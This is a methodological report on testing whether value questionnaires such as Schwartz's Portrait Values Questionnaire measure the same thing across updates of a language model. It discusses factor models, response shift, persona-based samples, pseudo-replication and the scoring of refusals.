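# Longitudinal measurement invariance of value questionnaires across AI model updates

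## Why a value score can change when the values do not

Researchers use a value questionnaire, a fixed set of items with a rating scale, to infer what a respondent considers important. Psychologists wrote the common ones for people, but researchers now also give them to large language models (LLMs), sometimes to the same model before and after an update. In an update, the developer replaces one checkpoint (a fixed version of the model's weights) with another. Researchers can attribute a difference in scores to a change in the model's values only if the questionnaire works the same way on both checkpoints. In psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, this condition is called measurement invariance.

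A single item illustrates the difficulty. *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)*, a pair of brief questionnaires, includes the portrait "She likes to take risks. She is always looking for adventures." Respondents rate how much the person described is like them, from 1 ("not at all like me") to 6 ("very much like me"). Suppose that over many administrations, the old checkpoint averages 3.2 and the new one averages 3.8.

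A new checkpoint may agree more strongly with a portrait that mentions "taking risks" because novelty and excitement now count for more across its answers. But it may also be giving higher numbers to every portrait. Or the change may be limited to this one item. If the update added many training texts in which "taking risks" means founding a company, and few in which it means driving too fast, agreement could rise with no change in how the model answers anything else about excitement. The rise could also be due to chance, since a model's answers vary from run to run. More runs will address chance, but they won't help distinguish between the other explanations.

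### The Portrait Values Questionnaire

The item follows the format of the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), which the psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed to measure the basic values in his theory. The theory arranges values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Each PVQ item describes a person in a sentence or two, and the respondent rates how much that person is "like me" on the six-point scale. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) covers the PVQ40, the shorter PVQ21, the revised PVQ-RR and the older Schwartz Value Survey.

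The PVQ21, which is also the Human Values Scale of the European Social Survey, measures ten values with 21 items, three for universalism and two for each of the others. The scoring instructions from GESIS, a German social science institute, recommend centring, which means subtracting a respondent's average over all items from each value score. Centring corrects for respondents who use higher numbers than others, but it barely reduces the effect of a change in one item. If one stimulation item rises by one point and all other items stay the same, the two-item stimulation score rises by 0.5, and the centred score still rises by about 0.45.

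The wording of the instrument changes as well. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* describes a new version with one gender-neutral statement per item, replacing two statements per item and separate forms for men and women. Comparisons between checkpoints should therefore use the same version. The PVQ-RR, which splits the circle into 19 values, has the broadest recent testing in people. In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) analysed answers from 53,472 respondents and found that it measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups. These results come from humans and may not carry over to a model.

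### The factor model for one item

Psychometricians commonly write the answer to an item as a straight line plus noise:

x = τ + λξ + ε

Here x is the rating, from 1 to 6. The latent variable, or factor, ξ (xi) is the unobserved quantity that the items should reflect, in this case the importance of stimulation. The loading λ (lambda) is the slope. If it is 0.8, a respondent one unit higher on ξ answers 0.8 points higher on average. The intercept τ (tau) is the expected answer when ξ is zero. The residual ε (epsilon) averages zero and contains everything else that affects the rating, including the randomness of sampling when the respondent is a language model.

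*Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equation, with α for the intercept, to examine the use of human tests on LLMs. It defines the loading as the covariance of the item with the factor, divided by the variance of the factor, and describes it as the "signal" in the item. Researchers infer the factor ξ from correlations between answers. For example, respondents who rate the risk-taker high also tend to rate other stimulation portraits high. The analysis therefore needs many respondents who differ from one another, and it is far from obvious what those are for a single AI model, as the next section discusses.

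A straight line only approximates responses on a six-point scale, because a respondent who already answers 6 cannot answer any higher. A variant for ratings with few categories uses thresholds, the points on a continuous scale at which the answer changes from one category to the next. *Using structural equation modeling to detect response shifts and true change in discrete variables* applies the approach to such items. The linear version is easier to follow, and the same problem arises in both.

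### Meredith's definition of invariance

Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, gave what is now the standard definition, and credited it to earlier work by Mellenbergh. In the notation used here:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

X is the set of answers, g is the group a respondent belongs to, and F is the cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability of each answer or a lower one. The equation has to hold for every value of ξ and every group. Meredith had groups such as sexes or age bands in mind, but he left the nature of the grouping variable open, so the occasion t can take the place of g:

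F(X | ξ, t) = F(X | ξ)

In words: once an analyst knows where a respondent stands on ξ, knowing which checkpoint gave the answers adds no information about them.

Measurement invariance does not restrict the latent variable ξ, which here stands for the model's values. Meredith assumed that ξ and the grouping variable are related, because otherwise the definition would be trivial. A test of invariance therefore does not show whether an update changed a model's values. A questionnaire can be invariant across an update that reversed them, or fail to be invariant across one that did not change them.

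The full definition is also stricter than comparing averages requires. If the new checkpoint's answers scatter more widely around the same average at each level of ξ, the definition is not met, but the averages remain comparable. Equal loadings and intercepts are enough to compare averages. Meredith called this strong factorial invariance, and most researchers now call it scalar invariance. Under it, any difference in item means between checkpoints comes from a difference in the factor mean.

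Meredith found a violation of invariance in twelve cognitive tests taken by 86 women and 71 men aged about 53. When he required three common factors to account for all the sex differences and held the residual variances equal, the model fitted poorly (chi-square 191.05 on 137 degrees of freedom, p = .002). Some tests differed between the sexes by more than the factors could explain. One was a test of general information, and Meredith attributed that gap to the men's longer education. Someone reading the raw scores could easily have mistaken it for a difference in ability.

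Comparing occasions instead of groups changes one thing in the model. Men and women are different people, but the same respondent units (whatever the analysis treats as respondents) may answer under both checkpoints. A unit that answers the risk item oddly the first time may well do so again, for reasons unrelated to stimulation. In *Using structural equation modeling to investigate change and response shift*, Verdam, Oort and Sprangers (2021) account for this by letting the residuals of the same item correlate across occasions.

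### What a difference in means contains

Average the item equation over all respondents at one occasion. The residual drops out, and ξ becomes its average, the factor mean κ (kappa). If the loading is the same at both occasions, the two item means are

μ₁ = τ₁ + λκ₁ and μ₂ = τ₂ + λκ₂

and subtracting the first from the second gives

Δμ = Δτ + λΔκ

The left side is what a researcher observes. On the right, Δτ is a change in how the item works, and Δκ is a change in the quantity the researcher wants to measure. A raw score adds the two together.

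The earlier rise from 3.2 to 3.8, with a loading of 0.8, has several possible explanations. If the intercept did not change, the factor mean rose by 0.75, because 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. If the factor mean did not change, the intercept rose by 0.6. The intercept could also have risen by 1 while the factor mean fell by 0.5, in which case stimulation became less important even though the score rose. More data on this one item would not show which explanation is correct, because there is one equation with two unknowns.

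Three items for the same value give three equations but four unknowns, because each item has its own Δτ and all three share Δκ. Assuming that each intercept stays the same across the update gives a testable prediction that every item changes by its λ times Δκ. With loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 1.0, a rise of 0.75 in the factor mean should raise the items by 0.60, 0.45 and 0.75. If the first item rises by 0.60 and the others do not move, a change in that item's intercept is a more likely explanation than a change in the factor mean. The tests of scalar invariance later in the report formalise this check, which is limited for the PVQ21 because it has only two items per value.

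The check cannot detect one pattern, in which every intercept rises in proportion to its loading. The item means then move exactly as they would if the factor mean had risen, so the two cases are mathematically identical within that set of items. When the loadings are similar, a general habit of giving higher numbers comes close to this pattern, and short measures in the PVQ format have no reverse-keyed items (items where agreement indicates less of the value) to offset it. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, measured such a habit on a personality questionnaire that does have reverse-keyed items. After they flipped the reverse-keyed answers, the two kinds of item should have agreed, but on a five-point scale they differed by 0.6 points for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, against an average near zero in a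 sample of about a million people. All three models are long out of date, and newer ones may behave better, but a change in this habit between checkpoints would look like a change in values.

The formula also needs equal loadings. Without them a third term appears:

Δμ = Δτ + λ₂Δκ + κ₁Δλ

Analysts often set κ₁ to zero because the latent scale has no natural origin, and doing so makes the last term vanish. But if the loadings differ, the size of Δτ still depends on where the analyst puts the zero, so a reported intercept change of 0.3 reflects that choice as well as the item. The usual procedure therefore tests loadings before intercepts.

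### Alpha, beta and gamma change, and response shift

Organisational researchers encountered this ambiguity in the 1970s, when they surveyed employees before and after training programmes and reorganisations. In 1976, Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager proposed three terms. *Comparison of Three Techniques to Assess Group-Level Beta and Gamma Change* (Schmitt, Pulakos and Lieblein, 1984) reproduces their definitions. Alpha change is a change in level while the instrument's calibration and the concept stay constant. In beta change, the respondent has recalibrated part of the scale, and in gamma change, the respondent has redefined the concept. *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change* (Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson, 1980) gives an example of beta change in which a respondent rates a behaviour 2 at the first survey and the identical behaviour 3 at the second.

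Bedeian and his co-authors also distinguished two ways a scale can move. In displacement, every 1 becomes a 2, every 2 a 3, and so on. In stretching, the distances between the numbers change. In the factor model, if each new answer equals a + b times the old one, an item's intercept changes from τ to a + bτ and its loading from λ to bλ. Pure displacement (b = 1) therefore changes only the intercept, while stretching also changes the loading.

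In 1982, Schmitt published an early factor-analytic test for beta change that examined loadings using variances and covariances, and left means to a separate step. Adding one point to every answer leaves variances and covariances unchanged, so the test would miss displacement. The shift would then appear in the means as alpha change, a mistake the typology was meant to prevent. Meredith later stressed that a test of strong invariance must model the means too. A comparison of checkpoints that reports only similar correlations or factor loadings can also miss displacement.

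Other techniques asked respondents for extra ratings. One collects an "ideal" rating beside the actual one at each survey, assuming that a shift in ideals cannot be real change. That works for ratings of a supervisor, but hardly for values, where the ideal is close to the thing under study. Another, the "then" rating, asks respondents to rate their earlier state in retrospect. Schmitt and colleagues compared three techniques on 110 students who rated a course before and after its first exam. The "then" and covariance methods led to reasonably similar conclusions, but the "ideal" method led to different ones. They thought it was too early to interpret the practical significance of beta and gamma change. A "then" rating makes little sense for an updated model, which has no earlier state to recall. But a developer who has kept the old weights can question the old checkpoint again, which is better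 than relying on memory.

Health researchers encountered this problem when patients rated their own quality of life. Someone with a chronic illness may report a good quality of life after a year of worsening symptoms, because the illness has changed what "good" means to them. Sprangers and Schwartz (1999) built a theory around this adaptation in *Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research*. They called it response shift, a term Howard and colleagues had coined. It covers changes in a person's internal standards (recalibration), in the relative importance of the parts of a good life (reprioritization), and in what quality of life means to them (reconceptualization).

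Oort (2005), in *Using structural equation modeling to detect response shifts and true change*, mapped these ideas onto changes that a factor model can detect. Verdam and colleagues illustrate his mapping with cancer patients before and after chemotherapy. Reconceptualization occurs if ratings of work relations begin to load on physical health. Reprioritization occurs if anxiety comes to load more heavily on mental health. Recalibration occurs if patients get used to nausea and rate the same physical state lower, which lowers the intercept. Only a change in the factor mean counts as "true" change. The table applies the mapping to the risk-taking item. Its matches with the 1976 terms are approximate.

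| What differs between occasions | Oort's term | Nearest 1976 term | The risk-taking item after an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which factors the item loads on | Reconceptualization | Gamma | Answers start to follow the power factor as well |
| Size of the loading | Reprioritization | Beta, if the scale stretched | Answers rise more steeply with the stimulation factor |
| Intercept | Recalibration | Beta | Answers are higher at the same level of stimulation |
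| Factor mean | "True" change | Alpha | All stimulation items move in proportion to their loadings |

*Response shift* researchers distinguish another kind of recalibration, in which the residual variance changes. Verdam and colleagues leave it out because it does not affect a comparison of factor means.

The term "reprioritization" can be misleading here. In health research, it means a change in the patient's values, which interferes with measuring health. A value questionnaire, however, is meant to measure the values themselves. A larger loading does not show that a model has "reprioritized" its values, because the loading describes how strongly one item reflects the factor. The average importance of the value appears in κ.

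### What "reads the item differently" means for a model

Under Meredith's definition, an item shows differential item functioning after an update if respondent units with the same level of the latent variable ξ give different distributions of answers to it under the old checkpoint and the new one. The method does not assume that either checkpoint understands the item.

Since ξ is unobserved, an analyst has to estimate it from the other items. In the running example, the analyst could give both checkpoints the same set of contexts, use the remaining stimulation items to estimate each unit's position on stimulation, and then compare ratings of the risk-taker among units at the same position. If the matched units still average 3.2 under the old checkpoint and 3.8 under the new one, the item has changed relative to the others. If the gap disappears after matching, it came from a difference in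 the factor.

None of this requires the model to have values in the human sense. Here ξ summarises how answers vary together, and the label "importance of stimulation" is an interpretation that needs other evidence, for instance from behaviour outside the questionnaire. Sühr and colleagues make a similar argument about personality in their 2026 paper. They see no way to prove that LLMs lack it, but one can test whether the measurement model behind a questionnaire accounts for LLM answers as well as it does for human ones. Comparing two checkpoints is somewhat less demanding because neither has to match a human sample. It does require the answers of both checkpoints to have a common factor structure. Without one, there is no ξ to hold constant, and the question of whether an item changed relative to it has no answer.

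Invariance may not hold even between two versions of one model. The same 2026 paper gives an example from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Fine-tuning a model on legal questions would raise its average score considerably, but its general intelligence would not have risen by that much. Similarly, an update whose training data bear on the subject of one or two questionnaire items can change a model's value score by more than its values have changed.

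A difference in parameters shows where the change is but not what caused it. The intercept of the risk-taking item could rise because "risk" now appears in different contexts in the training data. It could also rise because the developer trained the model to describe itself differently, which would affect any item that ends in "like me". Researchers with two stored checkpoints can test these explanations by rewording the item, removing "like me" and running both checkpoints again, whereas researchers studying patients can usually only speculate about such causes afterwards.

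## Deciding what counts as a respondent

Factor analysis needs respondents who differ from one another, and the covariance between two items shows why. If two items have nothing in common except the factor ξ, their covariance under the item equation is

Cov(x₁, x₂) = λ₁λ₂ Var(ξ)

When all respondents have the same ξ, its variance is zero, so it produces no covariance between items, however large the loadings. A survey of a thousand identical people could not show whether the risk-taking portrait reflects stimulation. Surveying one checkpoint in its default state, with no persona (a description of someone to answer as), comes close to surveying identical people.

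Sühr and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a 60-item personality questionnaire, the BFI-2, at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. Temperature controls how often a model picks something other than its most likely next word. Even at a temperature of 1, most items showed no variance, which ruled out a factor analysis.

They then created variance in two ways. In the persona design, the system prompt (the standing instructions given before a conversation) described one of 100 fictional people in a few short statements, for example a vegan who practises yoga daily and works in marketing. In the seeded design, they fixed the answer to the first question at one of the five options and asked the other 59 in the same context. Each design gave 100 completed questionnaires per model, but they had to drop a few items whose answers still did not vary.

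In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine recent models seven questionnaires, five times each in English and in Chinese. Most models answered much the same way every time, and GPT-5.4 was especially consistent.

It is also unclear what the answers to such questionnaires are a sample of. Sühr and colleagues write that GPT-4 could be one individual whose answers vary a little, or a population from which each prompt draws a different individual. Psychologists use questionnaires to describe individuals but can validate them only on groups, so an analyst has to choose what counts as a respondent before doing anything else, and there are four realistic choices.

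| Respondent unit | What the factor describes | Reachable sample | Claim about an update it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated samples of one prompt | Whatever differs from run to run | Thousands | The default answers moved by more than sampling noise |
| Personas or contexts | How answers shift together when the description in the prompt changes | Hundreds | The new checkpoint answers differently across the same people or situations |
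| Different models | How models differ from one another | About a hundred, many closely related | Newer models as a group differ from older ones |
| Retrained or fine-tuned variants | How differences in training move answers together | Tens, for small models | The update procedure shifts values, beyond the accidents of one training run |

### Repeated samples, other models and retrained variants

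Treating repeated samples from one model as respondents is the cheapest option, but also the weakest. In *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) collected 401 responses from each of three GPT models. They put two personality questionnaires in a single prompt and drew the temperature at random between 0 and 1. GPT-4 Turbo still gave the same answer to several items every time. Its answer to every item on a sadistic cruelty scale was "not at all like me" in all 401 responses, and the researchers had to leave the model out of the factor analysis.

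Drawing the temperature at random can also make items correlate for reasons unrelated to their content. A higher temperature scatters answers away from the most likely one, so scores on items that usually get a 5 would fall together and scores on items that usually get a 1 would rise together. Peereboom and colleagues guarded against this by collecting another 401 responses at each of ten fixed temperatures, but the factors were no easier to interpret.

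How the items are presented to the model matters more here than the number of samples. If each item is sent in its own request, the answers to items 1 and 2 in "run 7" are unconnected. An analyst could shuffle the run numbers separately for each item without losing information, so the expected covariance between items is zero. If all items share a context, answers can vary together, but partly because the model stays consistent with what it has already written. The seeded design relies on this effect, and a factor found there describes how strongly the first answer influences later ones. Sühr and colleagues do not explain how five possible first answers produced 100 questionnaires. At temperature zero, which they used for the persona prompts, most of the 100 would be copies.

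Using different models as respondents gives real variance, but the models are not independent. In Shao and colleagues' data, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly the same profile, while two Gemini 2.5 variants differed clearly. A list of a hundred models with a dozen from each large family therefore contains fewer than a hundred independent units. More importantly, under this design an updated model is a single respondent answering twice, which is far too little data to estimate loadings for the new checkpoint. The analyst has to assume that loadings estimated across many models also apply to it.

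Using retrained variants as respondents comes closest to supporting the claim a developer would want to make. Suppose a developer trains thirty copies of the old checkpoint on slightly different data, some with more text in favour of novelty and some with less, and then applies the same update to each copy. If scores on the stimulation items rise and fall together across the copies, the factor describes a way that training changes answers. A shift in the factor mean after the update is then an effect of the update procedure. Copies that differ only in their random seed might vary too little, so the developer has to vary the data deliberately.

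This is expensive, and outsiders can do it only with open weights. Thirty units is also a very small sample for the PVQ21, whose 21 items have 231 variances and covariances to estimate.

### Zhang et al.: a model as a distribution over contexts

For most tests this leaves personas or contexts as respondents, which are easy to produce and vary a lot. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea on a large scale. It put each of 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of values and attitudes, into 625 situations. The situations combine four circumstances (economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and position in a hierarchy) at five levels each. The study sent every question in a separate request to each of 106 models, which makes 151,250 requests per model, close to the 150,000 it reports.

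Zhang and colleagues scored each situation by weighting each possible answer by the probability the model gave it, then adding the results up into ten scores, one for each value in Schwartz's theory. This gave each model 625 profiles, one per situation, which they summarised with a mean and a covariance matrix. The summary separates a shift in the average profile from a change in how much the profiles vary. Two models with the same average can differ greatly in how much their scores vary with the situation, which a single average score would not show.

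The design has limits as a basis for invariance testing. Its ten scores come from a fixed assignment of questions to values, which five language models chose by majority vote, so the design does not test whether a common factor lies behind each score. All five models assigned a question about the importance of friends to stimulation and conformity, although benevolence, which concerns the welfare of people close to oneself, seems the more obvious choice.

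The 625 situations are also less varied than 625 unrelated situations would be. If the effects of the four circumstances add up, 16 independent shifts, four for each circumstance, account for every systematic difference among the situations. The situations form a grid that gives extreme pressure the same weight as no pressure, so their average depends on the levels the researchers chose and may not resemble the average over situations that users bring to a model.

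### From simulated people back to the default assistant

The same issue is more serious with personas, and it is the main difficulty with the approach. The factor mean κ is then an average over simulated people, so a rise after an update means that the new checkpoint portrays these particular personas as valuing stimulation more. Most readers of a report on value change will want to know about the default assistant, which is not in the sample.

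A simple model shows what the step from one to the other assumes. Let d be the default assistant's position on ξ, aₚ the pull of persona p away from it, and s the strength with which the checkpoint follows personas:

ξₚ = d + s·aₚ

Averaging over personas gives κ = d + s·ā, where ā is the average pull. If the update changes both d and s,

Δκ = Δd + ā·Δs

The persona result carries over to the default assistant only if the last term is zero, which happens when the checkpoint follows personas as strongly as before or when the pulls of the personas cancel out. An update that improves instruction-following may well raise s. If ā is 0.5 and s goes from 1.0 to 1.4, κ rises by 0.2 even though the default assistant's position hasn't changed. Every invariance test could still pass, because the items work the same way at both checkpoints. One clue would be the factor variance, which is proportional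 to s² and would nearly double.

The equation also favors the persona design by assuming that a persona shifts the default position. If a strong persona replaces that position, κ contains no information about d.

There is evidence that personas change how much a model's answers vary, as well as their average. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues compared a plain assistant prompt with several personas across 23 open models. As expected, scores on undesirable traits fell for a Buddhist monk and rose for an antisocial character. But when the researchers shuffled the questions, the monk's answers also varied less than the assistant's, and those of a persona with schizophrenia varied more. Values may also differ in how stable they are. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the situations moved power, stimulation and hedonism most, and universalism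 and benevolence hardly at all. Applying a result from one situation to another therefore looks safer for universalism and benevolence, but their stability also leaves little variance from which to estimate their factors.

An analyst can check the assumption by giving the default assistant the same questionnaire under both checkpoints. Zhang and colleagues measured such a baseline, with an empty system prompt and direct answers. The personas then supply the loadings and intercepts, and the default assistant supplies a set of average answers to place on that scale:

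1. Estimate λ and τ for each item from the personas.
2. For each checkpoint, find the single value of ξ that best reproduces the default assistant's average answers.
3. Check that this value fits all the items, and compare its change with Δκ.

As in the earlier example with three items, the default assistant's answers should rise in proportion to the loadings. If they do not, the scale built from personas does not describe the default assistant. If the items fit but κ has risen while ξ has barely moved, the report should present the result as a finding about personas. An item the default assistant always rates 6 cannot show a rise, so it contributes little to the check.

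Two more sets of personas make the check stronger. One consists of weak personas, whose details, such as a home town or a pet, have little to do with the value in question. Their average change should be close to the default assistant's. The other is written independently of the original set. If it gives a clearly different Δκ, the result depends on the choice of personas.

### Why 10,000 samples from 50 personas are not 10,000 respondents

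Treating 200 answers from each of 50 personas as a sample of 10,000 respondents is pseudo-replication. Answers from the same persona share its peculiarities, so repeated sampling measures those 50 personas more precisely without adding new respondents.

Suppose ratings of the risk-taking item have a variance of 0.64 between personas and 0.36 between repeated samples of the same persona. For J personas with m samples each, the variance of the overall mean is

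0.64/J + 0.36/(J·m)

With 50 personas and 200 samples each, the standard error is 0.113. Treating all 10,000 answers as independent would give 0.01, which is eleven times too small. The data are as informative as about 78 independent answers, and no number of extra samples from the same personas would raise that figure noticeably. Using the same 10,000 queries for 1,000 personas with ten samples each would reduce the standard error to 0.026.

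The error is more serious in a factor analysis. The usual chi-square test of model fit multiplies the misfit by the sample size minus one, so entering a sample size of 10,000 instead of 50 makes the statistic about 200 times as large. Quirks of a few personas would then look like overwhelming evidence against invariance. The covariances would also mix differences between personas with the noise within each one, and the two need not have the same structure.

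The simplest remedy is to average the repeated samples of each persona and analyse one row per persona. A multilevel factor model makes fuller use of the data by separately estimating the variation between personas and within them. An analyst who only wants to describe these 50 personas can treat them as fixed, and then more samples do help. But the conclusion no longer extends to other personas, and 50 rows are still few for estimating loadings.

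Personas may also not be independent of one another. A hundred descriptions that a language model wrote from one template may contain only a few distinct characters. The grid of 625 situations has a similar problem, because any two situations with the same level of economic pressure share that part of the prompt.

### Giving both checkpoints the same units

Both checkpoints should answer as the same personas, described in the same words, so that each persona's answers can be compared before and after the update. If the personas differ, a shift in the factor mean could come from them instead of the update.

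Pairing also makes the comparison much more precise. If the spread σ between personas is the same at both checkpoints and their ratings correlate at r, the standard error of the difference between two means over n personas is

σ√(2(1 − r)/n)

With 200 personas per sample and σ = 0.8, two separate samples (r = 0) give a standard error of 0.08 for the difference in means. If the same personas answer twice and r is 0.9, it falls to 0.025. An unpaired design would need ten times as many personas to match that. The analysis must account for the pairing, for example through the correlated residuals that Verdam and colleagues use, or the standard errors will be too large.

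Shao and colleagues tested one wording of their instructions in April 2026 and another in late June, through interfaces that the providers could have changed in between. They acknowledge that the differences they found between the wordings may include the effects of such changes. A researcher comparing two checkpoints can avoid this problem by querying both on the same days, in alternating order. This only works while the old checkpoint is available, so anyone planning to study an update has to collect data from it, or obtain its weights, before the provider withdraws it.

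### What to hold fixed and record

Pairing helps only if nothing but the checkpoint differs, and readers can judge that only from a full record. That record starts with the exact model identifiers, the dates and the complete text of the system prompt. An empty prompt is recorded too, because it is also a test condition. Shao and colleagues, by contrast, used a system message with rules for how an AI should apply items about people to itself.

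The next decision is whether to send one item per context or all items together. Separate requests keep earlier answers from influencing later ones, and they suit personas because the persona in each prompt links the items. When all items share a context, their order can affect the answers. Tosato and colleagues gave models questionnaires in 250 random orders, with earlier answers left in the context and the temperature at zero. Even for models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Using a single fixed order would hide this variation without removing it, since the two checkpoints may respond differently to that order. It is better to draw one set of random orders and use it for both checkpoints.

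The direction of the scale can also affect scores. A model that tends to pick the first option will score low when the list starts with "not at all like me" and high when it starts with "very much like me". An analyst can give half the personas one version and half the other, as long as each persona keeps the same version at both checkpoints.

Temperature should be set explicitly wherever the interface allows it. Shao and colleagues used each provider's default, which is reasonable for describing models as deployed, but an update can change the default. Reasoning models perform poorly at a temperature of zero, so Tosato and colleagues used 0.6 when comparing them with other models. The record should also state whether the model reasoned before answering and at what effort setting, since reasoning can change both the answers and their spread. For open models that answer directly, an analyst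 can skip sampling and read the probability of each answer option, as Sühr and colleagues did with Llama 2.

Refusals are easy to score wrongly. Sühr and colleagues scored every non-response as 3, the middle of the scale, which treats a refusal as a moderate opinion. Suppose the old checkpoint always rates an item 5, and the new one refuses 30% of the time and otherwise rates it 5. Under this rule the average falls from 5 to 4.4, although every rating the new checkpoint gives is still 5.

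Discarding incomplete questionnaires shrinks the sample and can bias it. In the study by Tosato and colleagues, one invalid answer voided the entire run. If a model refused each item independently 2% of the time, that rule would discard 59% of runs on a 44-item questionnaire. The remaining runs would come disproportionately from personas that prompt fewer refusals.

Shao and colleagues made up to five attempts to get a valid answer, then treated refusals as missing data. Even so, 13% of items had no answer, ranging from 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 38% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The gaps were not random. More than a quarter of the answers on emotional stability and on loyalty were missing, compared with less than 4% on social dominance. A classifier using only the pattern of missing answers identified the model 67 to 78% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing.

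Retries can also hide a change in how often a model refuses an item. If the model refuses half the time, five attempts leave only about 3% of answers missing, and the item looks unproblematic. The log should therefore record the outcome of the first attempt.

Full-information maximum likelihood, a standard way to fit factor models to incomplete data, can use whatever answers each persona gave. It assumes that whether an answer is missing depends only on the answers that are present. A checkpoint violates this assumption if it refuses to answer when it would otherwise have given an extreme rating, and the analyst cannot tell from the remaining answers whether this has happened. The analyst should report refusal rates for each item and checkpoint, and repeat the comparison without the items whose refusal rates changed most.

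## Choosing a questionnaire whose structure holds in model answers

An invariance test compares loadings, so the items need to load on the intended factors. If the old checkpoint's ratings of the stimulation portraits do not rise and fall together, there is no stimulation factor to compare across the update. An analyst can check this with the old checkpoint alone and should do so before looking at any answers from the new one.

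Most of the evidence comes from personality inventories, particularly those for the Big Five traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness). None of the factor analyses described below used a PVQ. They show how factor analysis tends to fail with language models, but anyone who wants to use the PVQ still has to test it.

### How many items a value needs

With k items, the data provide k(k + 1)/2 variances and covariances. A one-factor model uses these to estimate k loadings and k residual variances, with the factor's variance fixed at 1 to set the scale.

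A one-factor model of two items has four unknowns (two loadings and two error variances) but only three observed variances and covariances, which is too few to estimate the loadings. With three items there are six of each, so the model fits almost any data exactly, whether or not a common factor exists. The model can be tested only with at least four items, which give ten variances and covariances for eight unknowns.

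The PVQ21 is the weakest choice by number of items per value, with only two items for nine of its ten values. The PVQ40, which *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) used for simulated populations, measures the same ten values with an average of four items each. The PVQ-RR has more items in total but only three for each of its 19 values, according to *AI and My Values* (2026).

Fitting all the values in one model helps, because correlations with the items of other values supply the missing information, but it requires many personas. A model of the full PVQ-RR has 285 parameters (57 loadings, 57 residual variances and 171 correlations between factors), and a model of the PVQ40 has 125. Two hundred personas would be far too few for the PVQ-RR and rather few for the PVQ40. An analyst interested in only one value can fit a smaller model with that value, its neighbours on the circle and one opposing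 value.

The PVQ40 and the PVQ21 are not interchangeable either. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, gave both versions to eight open models and compared the resulting rankings of the ten values. The rank correlation averaged 0.74, but it was only 0.42 for the smaller GPT-OSS model and 0.46 for the smaller Qwen 2.5.

### Keying, centring and forced choice

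The PVQ has no reverse-keyed items to offset a tendency to give high ratings. Centring, the apparent remedy, interferes with factor analysis. In the PVQ-RR every value has three items, so each respondent's 19 centred scores add up to zero. One score can then rise only if others fall, which creates negative correlations unrelated to values. The covariance matrix also becomes singular because each score is fully determined by the rest, and standard estimation fails. The factor analysis should use the raw ratings, with centring kept for descriptive profiles.

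Forced formats have the same drawback. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) uses a Q-sort, in which people and models sort items based on Schwartz's 19 values into a fixed distribution. This prevents respondents from rating everything highly, but it also gives every respondent's ratings the same total. If p items have equal variances, their average correlation must therefore be −1/(p − 1), whatever the respondents value.

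LitmusValues, an instrument written for AI systems, presents 3,000 dilemmas with two possible actions each, according to the comparison of instruments in *GYROval* (2026). It converts the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, for 16 classes of value drawn from the published guidelines of Anthropic and OpenAI. These ratings can show that one value now ranks above another, but they provide no loadings or intercepts, so the tests in the next section do not apply to them as they stand. Testing them for invariance would require a measurement model made for comparative choices.

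### Wording and presence in training data

Many questionnaire items assume that the respondent has a body or a past. The HEXACO-60, a personality inventory, has an item about fear of travel in bad weather. The PVQ assumes less, but its portraits still describe people who seek adventure or want others to admire them. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) examined the content validity of five Big Five inventories, or whether their items suit what they are supposed to measure. Items adapted for language models could reach sufficient content validity, but the original human items did not.

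Personas reduce this problem because a persona can have a body and a childhood, but the problem remains when the default assistant answers the same items. Rewording the items would create a new questionnaire, and the evidence from 49 cultural groups for the PVQ-RR would no longer apply to it.

Moral foundations theory sorts moral concerns into categories such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire asks how relevant various considerations are to the respondent's moral judgments. The Moral Foundations Vignettes ask the respondent to rate how wrong another person's act is, for instance an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year. Because the respondent judges as an onlooker, the vignettes offer another way to avoid wording that assumes a life history. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis,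 2025) uses the vignettes and cites earlier work by Nunes and colleagues in which models were inconsistent between the two formats.

Questions from the World Values Survey have a different weakness, because they were not designed to measure Schwartz's values. In the scoring by Zhang and colleagues, one question can count towards several values, as the question about friends did. The scores for those values then correlate partly because they include the same answer, so a factor analysis would have to start from the individual questions.

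The questionnaire may also have been in a model's training data. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, call this data contamination and warn that the model may reproduce memorised patterns. In an example from *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o identified an item as part of a short Big Five inventory and linked it to extraversion.

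Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, tested 37 models on workplace questionnaires in Lithuanian and found verbatim recall of at most 4.7%. This makes copying less of a concern, but a model that cannot recite an item may still recognise which trait it is about. Models may also be more familiar with well-known English scales than with Lithuanian translations.

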